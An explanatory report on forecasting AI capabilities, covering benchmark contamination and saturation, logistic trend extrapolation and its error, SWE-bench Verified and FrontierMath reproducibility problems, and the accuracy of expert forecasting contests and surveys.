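# Forecasting AI capabilities from benchmarks, past trends and expert judgement, and how far such forecasts give early warning

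## Benchmarks, trends and expert judgement: the parts of a capability forecast

AI capability forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. Governments and AI developers use such forecasts to decide how soon they need safeguards, because some abilities that make a model useful, such as finding flaws in software, also make it dangerous. Forecasters use the scores of existing models on standard tests, the trend in those scores over past years, and the judgement of people who know the field or have a good record of forecasting.

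Capability forecasting is a young practice. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that too few forecasts have come due for anyone to know how reliable the methods are.

### What a benchmark score contains

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. Cybench, for instance, uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, and a model's score is the percentage it solves. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) lists four things besides the model itself that affect a score: the software around the model, the effort spent on getting a good result, the sample of tasks, and what the model had already seen.

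A scaffold is the surrounding software that gives a model tools and runs it through a task step by step. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) ran five models under three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and changing the scaffold alone moved one model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points. A trend line that mixes scaffolds can therefore jump even when the models have hardly changed. The study's advance prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds failed.

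Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured its effect on scores by writing 2,048 new four-choice tasks whose answers nobody could work out, then training two copies of each model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks. Each copy scored about 25%, the rate of pure guessing, on tasks whose answers it had not seen. Exposure to the answers added between 3.2 and 10.7 points. The study used only two models and deliberately repeated the exposure, so these figures cannot serve as a general correction. Keeping the test secret only partly solves the problem. Angulo and colleagues point out that a model may still have read the documents used to write the questions, or may look up the answers during the test.

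How much this harms a forecast is debatable. *AI in 2030*, a report by the research group Epoch AI, argues that over-fitting to benchmarks spoils comparisons between models at one moment but matters less for progress over several years, because past benchmarks had the same problem and real ability still rose with the scores. That is reasonable if over-fitting inflates scores by a roughly constant amount, but if the inflation grows as a benchmark ages, it makes the measured trend too steep.

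A benchmark is saturated when models score so near its maximum that the scores can no longer be used to distinguish them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks. Private test sets gave no visible protection, although only four of the 60 benchmarks had them. Forecasters can't use a saturated benchmark to track further progress, and they often lose it just as the ability it measures becomes interesting.

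### Why forecasters bend the line

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements and continuing it into the future. This is harder when the measurements are percentages, because they cannot go below 0 or above 100 and tend to change slowly near both limits. A benchmark has a few very easy tasks, a few very hard ones and many in between, so a steadily improving model's score rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The resulting S-shaped curve is called logistic.

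The usual remedy is to extrapolate the logit of the score, log(*s*/(100 − *s*)), where *s* is the percentage and *s*/(100 − *s*) is the odds of solving a task. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), a paper on predicting missing benchmark scores, explains that the logit has no upper or lower bound and spreads out scores that crowd together near 0 and 100. A straight line on the logit scale becomes an S-curve when converted back to percentages.

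If the best score on a benchmark rises from 20% to 40% in a year, the odds rise from 20/80 (0.25) to 40/60 (0.67), a factor of 8/3. A logistic trend multiplies the odds by 8/3 every further year, while a linear trend adds 20 percentage points to the score.

| Year | Straight line | Logistic, ceiling 100% | Logistic, ceiling 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 60% | 64% | 62% |
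| 3 | 80% | 83% | 78% |
| 4 | 100% | 93% | 85% |
| 5 | 120% | 97% | 88% |

The straight-line forecast exceeds the maximum score in year 5. Before that, the two forecasts are surprisingly close, and the logistic one rises faster for two years. The last column assumes that a tenth of the benchmark's tasks are faulty and that no model can solve them. By year 4, this assumption changes the forecast by eight points, about as much as the choice between the straight line and the logistic curve.

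Some evidence suggests that the logit is the right scale, not just a convenient one. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The harder test lowered scores by a roughly constant amount on the logit scale but not on a linear scale. The comparison covers only six systems, so the evidence is thin. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used such curves for forecasting and tested six methods by using only data from before a past date to predict scores already on record. Other forecasters avoid the ceiling on scores by changing the measure. Some use a time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time), and others use a capability index such as that of *A Rosetta Stone for AI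 Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one number per model.

A trend cannot be extrapolated from scores of zero on any scale. On the logit scale, for example, 0% is minus infinity, so there is no slope to extend. Epoch AI likewise says that prediction needs existing progress on a relevant benchmark. In September 2025, its example of a task that had shown little improvement was proving a substantive new theorem without help, which AI systems have since done. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* concludes that extrapolation works for tasks AI can already do to some minimal standard, and that a forecaster who relies on it alone will badly underestimate what is coming. Emergent abilities are hard to warn of early because they appear in larger models after the scores of smaller ones showed no sign of them.

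### How error grows with distance

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how far ahead a real trend can be trusted for the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They modelled the logarithm of each cost as a random walk with drift, in which it moves each year by a steady amount, the drift, plus a random shock of typical size *K*. The shocks persist because each year starts from the cost the previous year ended with.

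To forecast *h* years ahead, they took the average step over the past *m* years and added it *h* times to the latest value. Two errors then build up. The future holds *h* fresh shocks, each with variance *K*², which contribute *hK*². The average past step is itself only an estimate, with variance *K*²/*m*, and the forecaster multiplies its error by *h*, which contributes *h*²*K*²/*m*. Together:

error variance ≈ *K*²(*h* + *h*²/*m*)

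For transistors, Farmer and Lafond give a *K* of 0.24. With five past steps, the typical error one year ahead is 0.24 × √1.2, or 0.26 on the logarithmic scale, so the forecast price may well be off by a factor of 1.3. The factor is 2.1 five years ahead and 3.7 ten years ahead. With sixteen past steps, the ten-year factor falls to 2.6. The two sources of error are equal when the number of steps ahead, *h*, equals the number of past steps, *m*. Beyond that distance, uncertainty about the true slope is the larger source. Most AI benchmarks have only a few years of history, so their forecasts reach that point quickly.

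The formula understates the likely error in two ways. First, it assumes that *K* is known. When *K* must be estimated from the same short record, the expected squared error, measured against the estimated *K*², grows by a further factor of (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which is 2 for five steps and has no meaning for three or fewer. Second, it assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last. In some 6,000 test forecasts, Farmer and Lafond found squared errors about twice as large as that assumption implies, because good years tend to follow good years. They also found that faster-improving technologies were noisier, so forecasts of AI progress may have especially large errors.

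The benchmark that went from 20% to 40% has only one past step, so in the formula *m* is 1 and *K* must come from elsewhere. If experience with other benchmarks suggests a *K* of 0.3 on the logit scale, the forecast of 64% for the following year has a range of 54% to 73%, with about two chances in three that the score falls inside it. Two years later the forecast is 93% and the range is 82% to 97%. The error in logits has more than doubled, but the range in percentage points is narrower because the forecast is close to the maximum score. A confident forecast for a nearly saturated benchmark is therefore very weak evidence about ability.

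### Asking experts, and scoring their answers

Expert elicitation means asking people for numerical forecasts under set rules and combining their answers, often by taking the median. The rules matter because small differences in a question produce large differences in the answers. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116.

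Farmer and Lafond warn that shared information, herding and vested interest weaken expert opinion. They note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. They still recommend using experts alongside trends, because an expert can know that a laboratory has changed its training method, or that a benchmark is full of errors, before either fact shows up in the trend data.

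Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and results. If a forecaster is calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen. Someone who always gives the historical average can be calibrated without telling anyone anything new. The Brier score also rewards probabilities that are closer to 100% for events that happen and closer to 0% for events that don't. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and answering 50% to every question gives 0.25.

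Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risk from its models. The median forecaster gave 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for the models' autonomy. All three ratings rose. The squared errors are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12, and their average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% throughout. Nearly two thirds of the total error came from the 30% forecast. Three related questions are too few to prove a lack of skill.

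The Brier score, where lower is better, also gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 60% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.24. Claiming 90% to look decisive raises the expected score to 0.33.

### Three ways of combining the materials

The simplest way to combine trends with expert judgement is to show forecasters the trend and let them adjust it. The 2025 survey gave respondents the current best score on each benchmark and asked them to forecast the score at the end of the year. This method uses everything the forecasters know, but nobody can tell afterwards how much weight they gave to the trend. For Cybench, the median forecast was 62% and the actual score was 82%. Epoch AI read the respondents' reasons and suspects that failure to extrapolate was one cause of the gap. It can hardly be the main cause, because Pimpale and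 colleagues did extrapolate, and their curve gave 66% for January 2026.

Pooling means making the forecasts separately and then averaging them. The benefit depends on how correlated their errors are. If two forecasts are equally good and their errors have correlation *r*, the average has (1 + *r*)/2 times the error variance of either one. Averaging therefore halves the variance when the errors are uncorrelated and doesn't reduce it when they are identical. On Cybench, the average of 62% and 66% would still have been 18 points too low. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, the survey gave 88% and the curve 87%, against a result of 81%. On each benchmark, both methods erred in the same direction. Forecasters who study the same curve as the statistician add little independent information.

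A third approach is to model the causes of progress and have experts estimate the inputs that nobody can measure. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defends this approach in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) because so many considerations are hard to add up in one's head. Its advantage is that it makes disagreement visible. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute compared Epoch AI's inputs for one such model with those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Epoch AI put yearly growth in spending at 34% to 91%, while the superforecasters put it at 6% to 11%. Over ten years, spending would grow about nineteenfold at Epoch AI's lowest rate but not quite triple at the superforecasters' highest. When inputs differ this much, agreeing on the equations does little to narrow the disagreement over the forecast.

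### What counts as early warning

An accurate forecast is useless as a warning if it comes too late for anyone to act. The lead time is the time between the warning and the danger. The warning threshold is a measured capability level, set below the dangerous level, at which a developer or government has said it will act. A false alarm is a warning that is not followed by danger within the period it covers, and a miss is a danger that arrives without a warning.

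Suppose that a score of 80% on the benchmark that rose from 20% to 40% marks a dangerous ability, and that the alarm is set at 60%. On the logistic trend, the score takes exactly one year to rise from 60% to 80%, which gives a lead time of twelve months. If progress doubles in speed, the lead time falls to six months. At the original pace, lowering the threshold to 40% extends the lead time to twenty-two months, but more models will then set off the alarm without ever becoming dangerous, and developers who have responded to several false alarms may start ignoring it.

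The chance of a miss depends on noise and on how often systems are tested. With *K* at 0.3 and one test a year, there is about a 3% chance that the score rises from 40% past both 60% and 80% before the next test. With *K* at 0.5 the chance is 13%. More frequent testing is the obvious defence, and Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities arrive in the late 2020s. They also want triggers that an observer can check, such as an AI system completing a software project of several weeks on its own. Such a trigger gives warning only if it is set below the level of capability that is dangerous, and that level is usually a matter of expert judgement too.

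## SWE-bench Verified: what makes a benchmark score reproducible

Outside observers can check a trigger only if it uses a reproducible score, meaning that someone else can get the same result from the published tasks, settings and scoring. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real repairs to open-source software, shows how much work it takes to make a score reproducible. AI companies used it as a standard measure of programming ability from August 2024 until top scores reached about 95% in June 2026.

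### Building and filtering the tasks

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the original benchmark, *SWE-bench*, from GitHub, a website where programmers share and maintain code. Users report a bug as an "issue", and a programmer with a fix submits it as a "pull request". The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and dropped every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

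A model receives the text of the issue, on average 195 words, and the project as it stood before the fix, on average 438,000 lines of code. It must change the code without seeing the tests. The grader then runs the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, along with older tests that should still pass. If any test fails, the task counts as unsolved. In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

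Some tasks were nearly impossible. One was to fix a function that ignored a setting, but the solution could pass the test only if it produced a warning message with exact wording that the issue never mentioned. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers checked 1,699 of the tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests. Three developers rated each task separately, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious problem. This rule removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI picked the 500 from the rest.

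GPT-4o scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The new set has a higher proportion of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the developers had removed impossible ones. Plotting both scores on one trend line would make ability appear to double, even though the model was the same.

SWE-bench Verified tests a fairly narrow ability. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that the developers expected an experienced engineer to finish about 90% of the tasks within an hour. Nearly half of all the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django.

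### From 33% to 95%

Scores rose quickly at first, and Claude 3.7 had reached 62.3%, or 70.2% with a custom scaffold, when Brand and Denain wrote in June 2025. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the record then rose slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, and OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

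The slowdown did not last. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, up from 80.8% for the company's earlier Opus 4.6, according to *SWE-bench*, an online digest of Anthropic's report on the model. By June the benchmark was saturated, with Agentpedia, a website about AI models, listing 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5. Those two scores differ by two or three tasks, and Fable 5's is also affected by safeguards that pass some requests to another model.

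### What two laboratories must agree on

Two laboratories that report a score on SWE-bench Verified may have run different sets of tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5 and that Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Epoch AI uses 484, because the other 16 do not run reliably on its computers. A model that scores 74.9% on 477 tasks has solved about 357, so its score on all 500 could be between 71% and 76%. The real effect is usually far smaller. Epoch AI calculates that leaving out its 16 tasks would move GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

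The prompt also affects the score. Epoch AI tells the model in its prompt not to modify the tests. Without that instruction, a model might sensibly rename a function throughout the project, including in the tests, and then fail because the grader's copy of the tests still uses the old name.

The choice of scaffold usually affects SWE-bench Verified scores more than any other factor. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15%. Earlier models were even more sensitive to the scaffold. In the table below, the GPT-4 figures come from OpenAI and are for SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original SWE-bench. Brand and Denain collected the other figures, which are all for SWE-bench Verified.

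| Model | Score with one scaffold | Score with another |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (SWE-bench Lite) | 2.7% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33% | 57.6% |
| Claude 3.7 | 62.3% | 70.2% |

The DeepSeek model's two scores are almost 25 points apart. The lower one is from Epoch AI's own run, which used a scaffold whose tools some models often failed to operate, according to Brand and Denain. A low score can therefore mean either that the model cannot repair software or that it cannot use an unfamiliar editor.

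The right scaffold depends on the purpose. Running every model in the same scaffold makes for a fair comparison, and SWE-bench has a separate "Bash Only" ranking for this. Its main leaderboard accepts any system. The best result achievable with any scaffold is harder to reproduce, but it matters more for early warning, because people who misuse a model can choose their own software.

A token budget limits how many tokens, or short pieces of text, a model may read and write. Epoch AI allows two million tokens per task, plus 20 million for rereading text the model has already read, and says that models reach these limits only when they get stuck in a loop. Budgets can matter much more on other benchmarks. Epoch AI raised the budget for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, tenfold in November 2025 because models kept running out, and then had to retest recent models.

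The number of attempts can change a score even more. Some scaffolds produce several repairs and submit the most promising one. If a model solves a task half the time and can recognise a correct repair, five attempts raise its chance of success from 50% to 97%. Averaging five trials, as Anthropic does, makes the score less noisy but doesn't raise it.

Finally, both laboratories need the same grader and the same computing environment. Epoch AI blocks internet access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human fix, because a model could otherwise look up the answer. Hardware limits also affect scores. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, giving the model five times as much memory raised its score on a set of SWE-bench tasks by 1.54 points. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks need more computing resources, scores under the tightest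 limits and under no limits differed by 6 points.

When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environment and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly. It re-ran key models and removed the older results from its default graph. This is the right way to keep a trend consistent, but re-running models costs money, and the record becomes shorter because models that nobody re-runs drop out.

Published scores can also change. Fortune (2026) compared versions of OpenAI's launch page for its model Astra and found that one score for a rival, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was 83% the next day. Anyone copying scores into a dataset should therefore record when they copied each one.

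### How large the sampling error is

Suppose that two laboratories match all of this. The score is still uncertain as a measure of ability, because the 500 tasks are only a sample of the repairs that someone could have chosen. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error, or typical size of the error, is:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A score of 75% on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25/500) = 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about twice that on either side, from 71% to 79%.

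Two laboratories that run the same 500 tasks should agree more closely than this, because if their setups match, their scores differ only by chance from run to run. A model that always solves 350 of the tasks, never solves 100 and solves the remaining 50 half the time would average 75%, with a run-to-run standard error of √(50 × 0.25)/500, or 0.7 points. Two runs should rarely differ by more than 2 points, so a larger gap suggests that the setups differ. Averaging five runs cuts the run-to-run error to 0.3 points, but the total error in the score as a measure of ability falls only from 1.9 to 1.8 points, because the tasks are still the same 500.

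Sampling error is a serious problem for a trend through a few models. For example, scores rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. If the sampling errors in the two scores are independent, the 6-point difference has a standard error of 2.6 points, and the 95% range for the pace of progress is about 2 to 22 points a year, from near-stagnation to a very fast climb.

Results for each task would reduce this uncertainty, since both models faced the same tasks. If the newer model solved 50 tasks that the older one failed, and failed 20 that the older one solved, the standard error would fall to 1.7 points and the range would narrow to roughly 5 to 19 points a year. That range is still too wide to estimate precisely when models would cross a threshold.

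Scores can differ because of setup as well as sampling error. Anthropic advises scepticism about gaps below 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched. Fitting the trend line to more models would average out some of the random error, but it would not help if scaffolds improved steadily along with the models, because the slope would then include both improvements.

At a score of 95%, the standard error is only 1.0 percentage point, but on the logit scale it is 0.21, twice as large as at 75%, so later, higher scores should get less weight in a fitted curve. Sampling error does not explain the 13-point jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which is more than six standard errors.

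### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

Estimates of how many of the 500 tasks are faulty differ. Brand and Denain examined 40 of the tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved, judged 14 invalid, and estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was invalid. OpenAI later audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%), which is at least 16% of the benchmark, since the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks.

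Most of the faults were in the tests. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need, such as a new function, `get_annotation`, that the issue never mentioned. In another 18.8%, they checked for work that the task description did not mention. For example, one pull request had fixed three bugs and its tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.

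OpenAI calls the faulty tasks "extremely difficult or impossible". If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above 84%. Scores on MMLU, the older test of general knowledge, did stop near such a limit. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors and that the best models levelled off at around 93%. On SWE-bench Verified, Mythos Preview went well past the apparent limit two months after OpenAI published its audit. It failed about 30 tasks, so it must have solved at least 50 of the 82 faulty ones. A forecast that set the ceiling of an S-curve at 84% would have been far too low.

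If a model cannot see a test's requirements, it may still pass by guessing well or by remembering them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added it in about version 4.1. The model may have known this from later versions of Django rather than from the benchmark, and a programmer who knew those versions would have had the same advantage.

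OpenAI's other evidence is harder to explain unless the models had seen the tasks in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about every task, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5 had the answers, so a second model checked that its questions had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced human-written fixes or details of the task descriptions for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both the description and the fix when given only a task's ID.

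This proves exposure, but OpenAI does not say how many points it added to any model's score. Anthropic tried to find out for Mythos Preview by discarding tasks that showed signs of memorisation, using increasingly strict filters. According to the digest's page on contamination, the model kept a substantial lead over the others at every filter setting. Memorisation therefore probably does not explain the lead, although every model's score could still be somewhat too high.

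OpenAI said it abandoned the benchmark because of both problems, tests that reject correct repairs and training on the answers. It concluded that further gains increasingly reflected exposure to the tasks, stopped reporting scores and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI had warned in its 2024 announcement that models trained on internet text were likely to be contaminated. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", but Anthropic still included it in its June 2026 report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

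### The o3 score on FrontierMath

Nearly all of FrontierMath's several hundred problems are unpublished, which avoids the most obvious leak. Epoch AI created the benchmark with funding from OpenAI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored just over 25%, when models such as GPT-4 scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10% (Crouse, *OpenAI's o3*).

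The gap is about four times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three other possible explanations: OpenAI used a more powerful scaffold, more computation per problem, or a different set of problems. OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290. If the larger set includes the smaller one, the choice of problems cannot explain the whole gap, because a quarter of 180 is 45 problems, which is already 15.5% of 290 even if o3 solved none of the rest.

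The model had also changed. According to BusinessGhana, the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version of o3 on its own benchmark, said that the public o3 "is a different model" and that all released versions were smaller in computing terms. But o3-mini showed a similar gap. OpenAI reported 32%, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, and Epoch AI measured 11%.

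Glazer, a mathematician at Epoch AI, pointed out that OpenAI's announcements gave two scores for each model, one of 10% or less and another of 25% or more. Epoch AI's results are close to the lower scores, so most of the gap probably comes from how OpenAI obtained the higher ones. Glazer guessed that it used some mixture of extreme computation, tools, scaffolding and majority voting (taking the most common of many answers), and he was fairly sure that the public had no way to get that performance from the model. The 25% may well have been an accurate measure of what o3 could do at great expense, and it would have been useful as a warning, but nobody outside OpenAI could reproduce it.

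Gaps like this are less common on simpler tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, Epoch AI found that most developers' scores closely matched its own. In one exception, Anthropic reported 65% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points.

### Public tasks or private ones

The faults in SWE-bench Verified came to light because anyone could read the tasks, the human fixes and the tests, but that openness also let the answers into training data. Outsiders could do little to check FrontierMath, because only a dozen of its problems are public. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version followed in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together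 42% of the original 350. By then, scores on the faulty version had been published for more than a year.

Private tasks are also more accessible to some developers than to others. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns the 300 problems it first commissioned and has the solutions to all but 50 of them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the arrangement. Access doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems, but rivals and regulators have to trust OpenAI's word that it didn't, except on the 50 problems whose solutions it lacks.

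One compromise is to publish some tasks and hold back others of the same kind. A model that does much better on the public tasks has probably seen the answers. SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement, has public, private and held-out parts, according to the software vendor Morph. OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, but scores still depend on the scaffold. Morph says that models score 15 to 30 points higher with developers' own setups than with the standard one.

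Another option is to keep adding new tasks. Jimenez and colleagues designed their method so that researchers could add issues more recent than a model's training data. This keeps the answers out of training while leaving the tasks open to inspection, at least until the next model is trained. But it makes forecasting harder, because each year's score comes from a different test, and researchers have to run the old models on the new tasks before the scores can form a trend.

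## The forecasting contests of 2021 and 2022

MATH, a benchmark of problems from mathematics competitions, had almost no past scores from which to draw a trend in August 2021, when the best model solved 6.9% of the problems. Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group at Berkeley had released MATH earlier that year, paid forecasters to predict how fast the score would rise. His contest and a much larger tournament in 2022 were early tests of expert judgement about AI benchmarks. In both, most forecasters expected language models to improve far more slowly than they did.

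### Steinhardt's contest

In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) explains that the forecasters predicted the best score any system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, the general-knowledge test MMLU and two computer vision tests, one with images altered to fool the model and one with short videos. Each had a prize pool of $5,000, with larger payouts for the later years. The forecasters came from Hypermind, which typically pays professionals under a scoring rule that, like the Brier score, rewards honest probabilities.

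| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 68% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | somewhat lower |
| Short videos | 73.0% | somewhat higher |

The forecasters underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, where the results fell in the far tails of their probability distributions. The two vision results were less surprising, and progress on altered images was slower than they expected.

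The forecasters expected a model's odds of solving a MATH problem to double in the first year. Multiplying the odds by the same factor in each of the next three years gives 52% for June 2025, which is what they predicted. Steinhardt found that figure surprisingly high when he first saw it. Their forecast in effect followed a logistic curve, but the slope was far too gentle. The odds actually rose almost fourteenfold in the first year, and the score nearly reached the 2025 forecast three years early.

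The miss was so large partly because of timing. Google's model Minerva set the 50.3% record, and the result came out on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so a day earlier the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. Watching the record would still have given little early warning, because it didn't move before it jumped by 43 points.

Some forecasts were more accurate in the second year. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares the Hypermind forecasts for June 2023 with Steinhardt's own and with those of Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's range included the MATH result but again missed the MMLU result by a wide margin. Its median forecast for MMLU in July 2022 was 72.5%, although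 Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%. GPT-4 later scored 86.4%.

The MATH record kept rising, but very unevenly. The last score below comes from a Metaculus question by Barnett (2021), *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025*.

| Date | Best MATH score | Growth in odds since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 6.9% | |
| June 2022 | 50.3% | 13.7 times |
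| June 2023 | 69.6% | 2.3 times |
| January 2025 | 94.8% | 8.0 times, in 18 months |

The doubling that forecasters assumed in 2021 was about right for the second year and much too slow for the others. The question's rules did not allow calculators, so the 84.3% that GPT-4 scored in August 2023 by running code would not have counted. They also excluded a method that added about 10 points but used forbidden training data. Under looser rules, Steinhardt's own MATH forecast would probably have looked too low.

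### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on one of the threats. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the tournament's four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then revised them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing what other teams had predicted. At every stage they also wrote down their reasons, which came to more than five million words.

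Paying people for accuracy is hard when a question won't resolve until 2100. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the organisers used "reciprocal scoring" for the long-range questions, a method that rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. They also gave prizes for good written arguments.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of argument neither the superforecasters nor the experts had materially changed the other group's views. One question asked when "advanced AI" would arrive, which it defined by four tests including a two-hour Turing test. The spread of the superforecasters' estimates shrank by 38% during the tournament, while that of the AI experts grew by 35%. The final median was 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the AI experts,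 though only nine AI experts answered.

By 2025 some of the short-range questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred. One of these results was on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
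| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are far from independent, and multiplying the ratios to get about 65 to 1 for the experts' view would overstate the evidence. Treated as a single surprise, the results would favour the experts by perhaps three to one, which is modest evidence.

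The experts may also have been right about AI simply because they were optimistic about their own field and it happened to be moving fast. On climate technology, experts were again more optimistic than the superforecasters, but there their optimism made them less accurate. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. Over all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

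The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-range questions and beliefs about existential risk, so these scores are little help in deciding whose long-range warnings to trust.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, has asked much larger numbers of machine-learning researchers when machines will outperform humans at every task. The median date for a 50% chance was 2060 in its 2022 survey and 2047 in its 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Hadshar lists other surveys, published in 2017 and 2019, with medians of 2061 and 2060. The median had therefore barely changed for years before it moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. If that is what changed the researchers' minds, they revised their forecasts only after the advance that surprised them, so the surveys gave little early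 warning of it.

The wording of the question affected forecasts more than the year between surveys did. In the 2023 survey, the median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than the date for machines that beat humans at every task, a gap more than five times the 13-year shift. The date for full automation had itself moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116. The form of the answer also had an effect, as researchers who gave a probability for a fixed year implied later dates than those who gave a year for a fixed probability.

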